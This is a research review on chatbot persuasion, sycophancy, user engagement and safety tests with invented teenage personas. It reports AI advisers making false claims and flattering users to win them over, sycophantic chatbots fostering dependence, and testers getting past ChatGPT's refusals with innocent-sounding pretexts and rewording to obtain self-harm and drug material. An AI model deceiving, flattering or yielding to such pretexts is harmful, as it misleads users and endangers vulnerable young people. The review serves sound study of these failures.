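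The remarks about the headrest and the coffee are true, and she can check them from memory. Her question about helium was the right one, but the false reply stopped her from pursuing it. Jones and colleagues found false statements like this in 94% of the real conversations where an AI argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7% of those where it argued for a right one.

If the screen now shows the correct answer, the student learns the fact about balloons and finds out that the chatbot was wrong. Otherwise, she keeps believing the wrong answer, and her opinion of the chatbot doesn't change.

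### Questions that nobody marks

Outside an experiment, feedback depends on the question:

| Question to a chatbot | What the user finds out afterwards |
|---|---|
| How do I stop this tap dripping? | Within minutes, whether it still drips |
| Will this cover letter get me an interview? | Weeks later, yes or no, usually without a reason |
| Should I move my pension into this fund? | Decades later, when markets have also affected the result |
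| Was my sister being rude, or was she just tired? | Probably nothing |
| Why did my great-grandfather's village lose its railway? | Nothing, unless the user looks it up |

The tap question resembles the experiments that gave feedback, and the last two questions resemble those that gave none. The cover letter and the pension fall in between, because the feedback comes late and has several possible causes. Someone who gets no interview can't tell whether the letter was bad or another applicant was better.

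People can sometimes judge an adviser without being told the right answers. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants learned from the advice itself which human advisers were good. For example, someone who dates the American constitution to 1450 shows that he knows little history. A choice between two answers reveals less about what an adviser knows, and a chatbot can add an explanation that makes either answer sound plausible.

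Asking the chatbot whether it is sure may not help much. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work during a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model argued for its answers. In the conversations collected by Jones and colleagues, the AI dropped a wrong answer in 11% of cases where the participant had initially disagreed with it. It had been instructed not to do so, and a chatbot without such instructions might correct itself more readily. Even so, feedback from outside the conversation, such as from a fact-checking tool or a second source, is more dependable.

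### What a conversation adds to a bare answer

In the third experiment, half the participants got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. It read "The correct answer is", followed by the adviser's choice, and gave no reasons. On the final question, 17% of those who got the hint followed it, while 42% of those who had a conversation followed the adviser. Part of this gap may come from the labels, since the instructions said the hint came from "an experimental AI assistant" but called the conversation partner only "an advisor".

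Feedback had a similar effect on hints. After four correct hints, 25% of people followed the fifth, compared with 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People may just be learning whether a source tends to pick the right answer, which requires no rapport. The gap between a good and a bad record was larger for the conversational adviser (46 percentage points) than for hints (19), but the main test compared odds, and on that measure the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that talking to a chatbot makes people trust its record more.

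Conversation could still protect people if false answers were harder to defend than true ones. In comparisons where the AI's track record could not affect the result, it persuaded 81% of people when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The estimated advantage of arguing for the truth grew with people's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. The hints showed no such advantage, so people may notice that a false answer is weak only when the AI has to defend it.

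Almost all of the benefit went to participants who were both confident and right. Participants gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so the benefit applied to roughly one answer in nine. Some of the benefit also came from conversations in which the AI gave up. Without those conversations, it shrank from 10 points to 8 and was no longer quite significant.

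Rejecting false claims also didn't make people wary of later ones. Participants who got no feedback rejected many of the bad adviser's early claims, yet in the final conversation they followed it as often as other participants followed the good adviser. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

### Flattery and the willingness to think

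Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with persuasion. When the AI praised a participant's reasoning, the odds of persuasion were about 1.5 times as high, which would turn a 70% chance into about 78%. The association held when the researchers looked only at the AI's first message and accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation.

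None of the experiments randomized flattery, and an AI may praise people who already seem to be changing their minds. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of its conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40% of comparable ones, but GPT-5 was still very persuasive in the fourth experiment. Flattery therefore can't be the main source of the AI's influence, though it could still affect continued use.

Participants with a higher need for cognition, meaning a liking for effortful thought, were somewhat harder to persuade. A one-standard-deviation increase was associated with a 3.9-point lower rate of persuasion. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not harder to persuade. The researchers suggest that resisting a fluent argument depends more on willingness to examine it than on knowledge of the field. But most participants had little expertise, so the experiments provide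 little evidence about specialists.

### How far the design stacks the odds

The questions were unusually hard. Participants got about half of them right, as they would by guessing, so it was reasonable for them to listen to a source that seemed to know more. Low confidence also made people easier to persuade, but only on the final questions of the first two experiments. Without feedback, participants changed 89% of their unsure answers and 44% of the answers they were very sure of after the AI's advice. The adviser's record had no effect in either case.

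The researchers chose questions that made bad advisers hard to detect. For the first four conversations, they picked two questions that each participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two that the participant had answered confidently but wrongly. An adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with two of the participant's answers and disagreed with two. People usually judge a source partly by whether it agrees with what they already know, but participants couldn't use that to tell these advisers apart.

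Most of what people are sure of in everyday life is true, so a chatbot that was always wrong would soon contradict something obvious, such as the user's own address. The experiments therefore exaggerate how long such a chatbot could go unnoticed. They apply better to questions where users have little reliable knowledge, or to a chatbot that is wrong only about certain subjects.

Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, and in the first experiment they spent an average of 1.2 minutes on each conversation. People might check more carefully if mistakes cost them money, but they might also rely more on an adviser if they were anxious about being wrong. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger. All five conversations took place in one session, so the results don't show what people learn over months of use.

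The advisers were also instructed to defend a position whether or not it was true. An ordinary chatbot asked about the sourdough would most likely say day 9. The experiments measure how well a capable model can defend a wrong answer, not how often chatbots give one. A model that is wrong by accident might argue less skilfully, or it might be more convincing because none of its other statements conflict with the mistake.

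### AI and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some people got advice from GPT-5 and others from a fellow participant with the same instructions. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the AI and 65% of the time when it was a human, including conversations where the adviser supported the answer the participant already had. In first conversations where the adviser and participant disagreed, the AI persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 50%.

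A good record made people more likely to follow the AI, but not human advisers. On the final question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference, even though participants could tell that the better advisers had made fewer mistakes.

One reason may be that the human advisers gave poor explanations. They had no special knowledge, and in about half the conversations they had to argue against their own original answer. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". A participant who learns that this adviser was right may reasonably think the adviser was lucky.

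The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' and arrived after a similar delay. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, likewise attribute the AI's lead over skilled debaters to the amount of information it could supply quickly. The debaters lost even when offered cash bonuses of £1,000. The AI also influenced behaviour and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a children's charity.

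### Arguing less with a machine

People may also listen differently when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some thought their partner was an AI and others thought it was a person. A language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's view, so the quality of the arguments can't explain any difference between the groups.

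Participants who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed outright less often, used "but" and "however" less, and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks arguing back less made them easier to persuade, because each rebuttal makes people think of another reason for what they already believe.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many thought its position was fixed or that it could not really hold an opinion. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, so there seems to be less point in arguing with a partner whose mind can't change. Three further tests support this explanation. The AI label lost some or all of its advantage when Tomaino told participants the AI could be persuaded, when participants had the goal of persuading their partner, and when they read a message they couldn't answer.

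The researchers Tormala and Lu offer a competing explanation (Stanford University, 2025). They also found people more receptive to opposing messages with an AI label, and their participants thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Those perceptions should help a one-way message too, but Tomaino's advantage disappeared with one-way messages. Both explanations may apply, and their importance may depend on whether information matters more than taste for the subject.

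Probably neither explains much of the gap that Jones and colleagues found. On the final question, the AI persuaded about 70% of people and the human advisers about 48%. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human. At the end, 94% of people with an AI adviser thought it was an AI, but so did 53% of people with a human one. For these beliefs to explain the whole 22-point gap, thinking the adviser was an AI would have to raise the rate of persuasion by more than 50 points. Among people with human advisers, the rate differed by only 4 points between those who suspected an AI and those who didn't, which could be chance.

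This calculation is rough because people reported their beliefs after the conversations, and those beliefs were not randomly assigned. The same problem affects a result from Salvi's debates that seems to favour Tomaino's account. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, people who thought their opponent was an AI were more likely to shift their opinions. But losing the argument may also have led people to think their opponent was an AI, because it had argued so well.

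Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues disagreed openly more often with human advisers (39% of conversations) than with AI ones (29%), as Tomaino would predict. However, the AI figure includes the student experiments, and the human advisers' weaker arguments gave people more to object to. In the conspiracy experiment by Boissin and colleagues, it also made no difference whether the adviser was labelled an AI or an "expert", perhaps because people see little point in arguing with experts either.

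Encouraging people to argue with chatbots would not necessarily make their beliefs more accurate. Tomaino's topics had no right answer, so resisting persuasion could not make his participants less accurate. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the advisers were right in most of the early conversations, and accuracy on those questions rose from 50% to 69%. People who had spent those conversations defending their original answers would have missed much of that gain.

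## Whether an agreeable tone keeps people using a chatbot

Even when flattery persuades nobody, it may bring people back to a chatbot because they enjoy talking to it. Researchers measure this engagement in four ways, which can give conflicting results.

| Measure | What researchers record | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | How satisfied people are, or how likely they say they are to use the chatbot again | Saying so commits them to nothing |
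| Choice | Which of several chatbots people pick | The result depends on the alternatives |
| Length of conversation | Messages or minutes | People also write more when they are confused or annoyed |
| Use over weeks | Sessions, or minutes per day | People may come back because someone pays them to |

Judging chatbots by conversation length can favor the ones users like less. For example, one person might ask a chatbot how to reset her router, get the answer in a single message and give it five stars, while another spends forty minutes arguing with a shop's chatbot about a refund and gives it one star.

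### A choice between three chatbots

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 500 Americans described a personal situation and discussed it with three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. Participants used the versions in random order, without knowing which was which, and sent three messages to each. They then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

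The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Judging by the published test statistic, the remaining choices were split fairly evenly between the other two versions. People who chose the sycophantic version were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective.

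People can feel understood after three messages, but they can't yet tell whether the advice works. Someone who asks whether to leave her job may not know for a year. Asking people to choose a chatbot after such a short trial therefore favours qualities they notice at once. Even so, 45% of participants preferred a chatbot that didn't take their side.

All three versions had the same instructions on tone and format, so the preference seems to be mainly for agreement. But the researchers made the neutral version by having a model remove affirming language from ordinary replies, which may also have removed some friendliness.

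*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in people's ratings. In its most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. According to the 2025 preprint, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher, an increase of about 13%. They also had more trust in its ability and honesty.

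The approving chatbot left people about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Some of them described the chatbot as objective or fair.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues tested approval and tone separately. Its 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Approval raised their stated likelihood of returning by 0.83 points, but style had no significant effect on it. Approval therefore seems to matter more than tone, at least when people are asking who was to blame.

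Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so their results could mean either that approval attracts people or that condemnation repels them. The choice between three chatbots suggests that approval attracts some people, since most preferred the sycophantic version to a neutral one. But condemnation may explain part of the change in how people saw their conflicts. In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did.

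### Lower ratings but equally long conversations

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the "objective" persona to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. The researchers first tested the personas without human participants, then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three political proposals, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the personas.

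| Persona | Test replies that validated the user | Questions answered correctly after repeated pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective persona (five-point scale) | Average exchanges per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 82% | – | 3.57 |
| No special instructions | 78% | 60% | +0.64 | 3.38 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 45% | +0.47 | 3.41 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 9% | +0.52 | 3.28 |

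People were less satisfied with the objective persona than with any of the others, and found it less respectful. They also trusted it less than the persona without special instructions. Yet their conversations with it were about as long as those with the other personas. They were slightly the longest on average, but the differences were well within what chance would produce.

The similar lengths of the discussions don't show that people would have returned to all four personas equally often, because the researchers capped each discussion at seven exchanges and participants had a paid task to finish. Disagreement may also have led some people to give up early and others to stay and defend their opinion.

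A second experiment had 198 people draft two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the personas. Again, the number of exchanges hardly differed between personas, averaging about three per email. But people added 15 words to their drafts after feedback from the objective persona, compared with 7 after feedback from the mildly sycophantic one. Someone who thinks less of a chatbot may therefore still make more use of its feedback. The extra words didn't measurably improve the emails.

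Neither sycophantic persona was significantly more popular than the model without special instructions. That model already validated users in 78% of its test replies, so further validation may have added little to its appeal. This is compatible with the results of the choice between three chatbots, in which the neutral version lacked the affirming language of ordinary replies. Perhaps people like about as much agreement as chatbots already give them, but not much more. However, the discussion experiment had only about 50 people per persona, so it could have missed a modest preference for more agreement.

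Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both how much the chatbot agreed and how it spoke, so people may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective persona expressed it. The difference matters to developers because they can make a chatbot more tactful without making it less accurate. The low ratings for respect suggest that a lack of tact was part of the problem, but some people may find any contradiction disrespectful.

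### Agreement, flattery and enthusiasm

A chatbot can agree with someone without praising them, and vice versa. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire that separates such behaviours. Participants read a conversation between a person and a chatbot instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the person's view, then rated the chatbot on a series of statements. Their answers fell into three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (eagerness to please) and excitement.

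The table shows how each correlated with readers' trust in the chatbot and their intention to use it, in two samples of just under 300 people each.

| Behaviour | Example of a statement | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported A's viewpoint | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
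| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

Readers were more willing to use a chatbot that seemed enthusiastic and less willing to use one that seemed to grovel, but agreement on its own made almost no difference. The good and bad impressions cancel out in an overall sycophancy score, which had a correlation of −0.01 with intention to use in both samples.

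Agreement may appeal slightly to readers, despite the near-zero figures. Chatbots that agreed a lot also tended to seem obsequious, which put readers off and could have offset this appeal. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, among chatbots that seemed equally obsequious and equally enthusiastic, an increase of one standard deviation in agreement would go with an increase of about 0.14 standard deviations in intention to use.

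These correlations are between answers from the same person, and those answers may reflect how much that person likes the chatbot overall. A reader who likes B may call a cheerful reply enthusiastic, while a reader who dislikes B may call the same reply excessive flattery, a phrase that already implies disapproval.

Readers were also judging a chatbot that agreed with someone else. An onlooker doesn't get the pleasure of being told she was right, and may notice flattery that the recipient would miss. This could explain why agreement mattered so little here but attracted people discussing their own problems. Having people rate their own conversations on the same statements would help test this explanation.

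### Weeks of conversation, and talking to people afterwards

The largest study by Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some were given no chatbot. The others each had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot said they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, than that of people who used the neutral chatbot. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for more than half of this difference, while feeling more certain did not account for it. Of people's reactions to the conversations, only feeling understood grew stronger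 over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions.

But people did not keep using the sycophantic chatbot for longer. About 84% of participants given a chatbot completed all twelve sessions, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three versions. Participants received a bonus for finishing, which may have kept people talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned. The experiment therefore shows a change in what people said they would do, but not that they would do it unpaid.

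The sycophantic chatbot also lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, which they rated 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral chatbot. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that understands people effortlessly makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. In their data, the lower satisfaction was linked to how close the chatbot came to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

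In a separate experiment, 592 people each named someone they would normally ask for advice, had one conversation about a problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, and then imagined raising the problem with that person. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to explain themselves to that person, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

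Both effects were small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the sycophantic chatbot's user would expect more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The participants also only imagined the second conversation, and a friend who listened well might quickly have changed their minds.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a randomized trial that followed 183 people for 21 days, found no overall effect of a companion chatbot on their social relationships. This gives some reason for caution about claims of social harm, but it doesn't contradict the other three-week study, which compared two styles of chatbot. A trial of this size could also easily miss an effect as small as 0.19 points on a seven-point scale.

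In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They measured average daily use of 4.35 minutes for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice.

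The difference in time between text and speech is weak evidence about tone, because listening to a reply can take longer than reading it. The two voices are a better comparison, and the engaging one added only 36 seconds of use a day. The request for five minutes of use probably influenced all three averages. Expressiveness is also different from agreement, so this result can't show whether people would use a sycophantic chatbot for longer.

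In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned chatbot on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use their chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely people may have had more reason to talk to a chatbot. A company that measures success by time spent could therefore count heavy use by lonely or dependent people as a success.

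### When a link between people is not a change within them

Surveys can follow people for longer than most experiments, but their results can mix differences between people with changes within a person. For example, people who see a chatbot as a companion might trust it more than people who see it as a tool because they are more trusting in general. In that case, someone who starts to see it as a companion wouldn't necessarily come to trust it more.

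Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, tried to separate these patterns in a four-wave survey of people who used conversational AI, which began with 618 people and ended with 485. In each wave, users' enjoyment of the AI and their perception of its intelligence helped explain the link between seeing it as a social actor and finding it credible. Whether they mainly typed or spoke to it did not help explain that link.

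The researchers then compared each person with her own average. If the explanation holds over time, a user who finds the AI more social than usual in one wave should later enjoy it more or think it more intelligent, and then find it more credible. The analysis did not support this sequence. The links within each wave may therefore reflect lasting differences between people, although the analysis would have missed any effect that faded between waves.

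The survey measured credibility, not continued use. But the same problem affects any claim that people return to a chatbot because they like its manner. People who like a chatbot will usually praise its manner, whether or not that is why they return.

### Confident wording and complexity matching

None of these studies, or the earlier ones on belief and persuasion, randomly assigned confident wording or complexity matching and then recorded whether people chose to come back. The closest evidence on confidence is that people preferred to hire stock advisers who sounded overconfident, and that an AI system seemed more useful when it displayed high confidence scores. The first finding involved human advisers, the second involved numbers instead of wording, and neither study measured repeated use.

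Ross and colleagues' experiment on financial misconceptions offers a clue about complexity. Participants were required to send at least three relevant messages, and how often they did so is a crude measure of conversation length. People with the matched chatbot met the requirement least often, so matching didn't seem to prolong the conversation. People with the below-level chatbot met it most often but rated their chatbot the least useful, so here too, longer conversations didn't go with higher ratings. The groups also differed in financial knowledge, which could have affected how much people had to say.

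A direct test would give people a free general-purpose chatbot, randomly vary how confidently or how simply it writes, and count the days on which they open it. Researchers should not pay people to use it, and should let them use other chatbots. Velez and colleagues' experiment on hidden persuasion shows that researchers can run a chatbot for thousands of people for eight weeks, but it again used a survey to measure the drop in people's willingness to keep using the chatbot.

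## Why adapted answers could make harmful content more dangerous

Most experiments on adapted answers covered topics such as trivia or an invented flood budget, where being wrong does the reader little harm. Campaigners worry more about answers that could get someone hurt. In the best-known test of such answers, *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT in July 2025 and asked about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol.

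The researchers registered three ChatGPT accounts, one for each subject, and invented a vulnerable teenager for each account. They spent up to two hours per teenager working through a list of 20 prompts. They also accepted ChatGPT's follow-up suggestions when they thought these might lead to harmful material. If ChatGPT refused a request, they tried again with an innocent-sounding reason for asking. They labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour.

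*Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes more than three hours of ChatGPT's conversations with invented teenagers, which the Associated Press reviewed. Of the 60 prompts, 45 produced harmful answers, the first of them within two minutes of registration. ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and often mentioned a crisis hotline, but then wrote detailed material tailored to the teenager.

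### What the 53% measures

To get a larger sample, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, the interface that other software uses to reach its models. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful, or 53%. The share was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 66% for eating disorders.

These 1,200 responses came from API prompts sent without an account or a date of birth, although Education Week (2025) presents them as the result of the conversations with the fake teenagers. A few prompts mentioned school or parents, and one gave an age, but most could have come from anybody. The 53% figure is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT adapts to a child.

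Whether a response was harmful depended mainly on the prompt. Each of the 60 prompts was run 20 times through the API, and 24 of them never produced a harmful response. Of the 720 responses to the other 36, about 89% were harmful.

The teenagers' conversations produced harmful answers to nine more prompts than the API did, even though the researchers sent each prompt to the API 20 times. Of the test's results, this comes closest to showing that a persona, or the earlier part of a conversation, made ChatGPT more compliant. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's hidden instructions made it more willing to help than the bare model, but their own persistence after refusals could also explain the difference. The test had no matching adult accounts to show whether age mattered.

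Almost half of the harmful API responses (297 of 638) offered to continue, for example by making the same material more personal. Some of these offers encouraged further harm, though Education Week's summary implies that all of them did.

### Tailored to the request but not to the child

ChatGPT used the personal details that the researchers supplied, but O'Brien and Ortutay report that it seemed to ignore the date of birth on the account and more obvious signs that it was talking to a child. An adult giving advice in person would probably have noticed the child's age first. Part of the failure was therefore that ChatGPT adapted its answers too little.

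The pretexts worked because ChatGPT adapts its answers to the reason a user gives for asking. That is usually helpful, since a teacher preparing a lesson on drugs needs a different answer from a pupil who wants to take them. But a chatbot can't check whether that reason is true. The Center for Countering Digital Hate adds that ChatGPT also takes earlier messages into account, so one pretext could work for many later requests.

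OpenAI replied that it was still refining how ChatGPT can "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations" and was working on better ways to detect distress. It said some conversations begin harmlessly and become more sensitive later. According to O'Brien and Ortutay, the company did not directly address the findings or ChatGPT's effect on teenagers.

### Retests in 2026

OpenAI has since begun adapting ChatGPT to users' ages as one of its safeguards. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the company introduced parental controls in September 2025 and said in January 2026 that it would estimate users' ages and automatically give children an under-18 version. CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) reports that the company launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections and monitoring.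 ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and settings applied to accounts known or suspected to belong to people aged 13 to 17.

The Youth AI Safety Institute compared answers to the same prompts before and after the August launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Some protections held, including refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed or got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. Test accounts with an adult's date of birth never switched to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI disputed the institute's findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

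The group behind the 2025 test repeated it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) carries the group's announcement under the name Center for Countering Digital Harm. This time the researchers used four accounts for 13-year-olds, in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and began with 120 prompts on the same three subjects. Tech Times UK (2026) reports that they counted an answer as harmful if it contained information that could enable the behaviour or presented the behaviour as positive or normal, even if the answer also included a warning.

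| Test | Who seemed to be asking | Did researchers try again after a refusal or safe answer? | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, conversations | 13-year-olds | Yes | 75% of 60 prompts |
| 2025, API | Nobody in particular | No | 53% of 1,200 responses |
| 2026, first attempts | 13-year-olds | No | 41% of 120 prompts |
| 2026, after rewording | 13-year-olds | Yes | 82% of 120 prompts |

Only the 41% figure comes from teenagers' accounts, so the drop from 53% does not show that ChatGPT became safer. The figures from persistent questioning, which are more alike in method, rose from 75% to 82%, but with so few prompts that difference could easily be chance. Wording mattered a great deal in the 2026 figures, where rewording turned about seven in ten of the answers that were safe at first into harmful ones.

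Other chatbots have similar weaknesses. *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, from IBTimes UK, reports a March 2026 test by the same group and CNN, again with accounts for 13-year-olds. Eight of ten popular chatbots helped users plan violent attacks. The two exceptions suggest that developers can prevent much of this.

### A curious user and nine conspiracy theories

The invented teenagers asked for dangerous material outright. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) at the Queensland University of Technology in Australia ran a milder test. They played a "casually curious" user who has heard a rumour and wants to know more. In late 2024 they asked seven chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, between 5 and 15 questions about each of nine conspiracy theories. They started a new chat for each theory and cleared the earlier history.

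All seven tended to answer conspiracy claims with facts. Grok's "Fun Mode" did worst: it joked about the claims, treated them as equal to the official findings and pointed users to websites that promote them. Gemini, by contrast, gave a stock refusal to 36 questions. Theories with racist content met the most open disapproval, while questions about the assassination of President Kennedy often got a noncommittal reply. FitzGerald, writing for general readers, warns that some chatbots "will even encourage" such conversations, which is much truer of Grok than of Perplexity.

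Some of the questions were neutral, such as "Who killed JFK?", and others took the theory for granted, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of their answers to leading questions and 73% of their answers to neutral ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they told users what they already believed. They were also noncommittal slightly less often when the question was leading (14% against 18%). But they showed empathy slightly more often (10% against 7%), so they may have adapted their tone a little to the user.

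The researchers asked single questions and did not follow up on the answers. They note that a convinced believer might keep asking until the chatbot gave in, as the fake teenagers often did. The models they tested are also about two years old.

In both kinds of test, researchers counted harmful responses to questions designed to provoke bad answers, so the results can't show how often real teenagers receive such answers. The tests also didn't include readers, so they can't show what anyone would believe or do after reading one. A high share of harmful responses is a good reason to fix a chatbot, but it doesn't show how many people would be hurt.

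### Four premises

The case for thinking that adaptation raises the danger has four premises:

1. The chatbot adjusts its answers to the user.
2. People find adjusted answers easier to understand and believe.
3. Some of the answers are harmful.
4. People who know less about a subject are less able to notice.

If all four are true, the same harmful content does more damage when a chatbot adapts its answers to each user than when it writes the same way for everyone, and much of the extra damage falls on the people who know least.

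Direct evidence supports the first premise. Models change the reading level of their answers when their internal estimate of the user's expertise changes, and ChatGPT tailored material to the invented teenagers. Direct evidence also supports the third premise, although persona tests can't measure how common harmful answers are in ordinary use.

Adapting an answer to its reader could make harmful content easier to understand and more believable. Simplifying text does improve comprehension somewhat, but the evidence on belief is mixed. Answers matched to people's financial knowledge did not reliably correct more misconceptions than answers that were too technical, and warmth made chatbots more persuasive in some experiments but not in others. Nobody has yet tested the effect of adapting a harmful claim to a beginner.

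The evidence for the fourth premise is indirect. O'Brien and Ortutay cite research by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, in which teenagers aged 13 or 14 were significantly more likely than older ones to trust a chatbot's advice. People who trust a source have less reason to look for problems in its advice, though this doesn't mean they will miss them. However, students who rated themselves as more expert in logic or physics were no harder to persuade of a wrong answer, though few of the students knew much about either subject.

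### Believing an answer and using it

This reasoning applies to some kinds of harmful content better than others. A false claim that a herb cures cancer does harm only if someone believes it, so making it more believable makes it more dangerous. People found false health claims more credible when they came from a conversational chatbot.

Researchers labelled much of the material in the persona tests harmful, even though it was not false, because a teenager could use it or because it made something dangerous look attractive. Such an answer may contain no error for the reader to notice. A teenager who asked for it may need no persuading, but she may not understand how serious the risk is.

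Adaptation could still make this material more dangerous by saving the user effort. With general information, she has to work out how it applies to her, and while doing so she may stop, or ask a friend who talks her out of it. A plan that already includes her details removes that step. This is plausible, but none of the experiments on belief and persuasion tested it, because they measured whether people changed their minds, not how easily they could carry out something they already wanted to do.

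### An example with invented numbers

For harmful claims that work through belief, simple multiplication shows how the premises combine:

believed dangerous answers = number of answers × share that are dangerous × share of dangerous answers that readers believe

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Chatbot | Dangerous answers in 1,000 | Share of these believed | Believed dangerous answers |
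|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the same way for everyone | 20 (2%) | 30% | 6 |
| Adapts its wording only | 20 (2%) | 40% | 8 |
| Adapts its wording, and its claims get worse | 30 (3%) | 40% | 12 |

Raising belief from 30% to 40% increases the total by a third. If the dangerous share also rises from 2% to 3%, the total doubles, because the two increases multiply. The rise in the dangerous share represents cases where a model is less accurate for certain users, as some older models were when given a biography describing someone with little education.

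Adaptation could also lower either number. If a chatbot recognized worried or very young users and took more care with them, the share of dangerous answers might drop to 1%. Even if users believed 40% of those, they would believe 4 dangerous answers, fewer than without adaptation. If the adapted wording put readers off, as it sometimes did in the flood experiment, belief might fall below 30%.

The example also leaves out whether people act on what they believe. Some people who believe a dangerous answer will do nothing about it, and one answer that someone acts on can do more harm than a dozen that people only believe.

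### Couldn't a teenager find the same things by searching?

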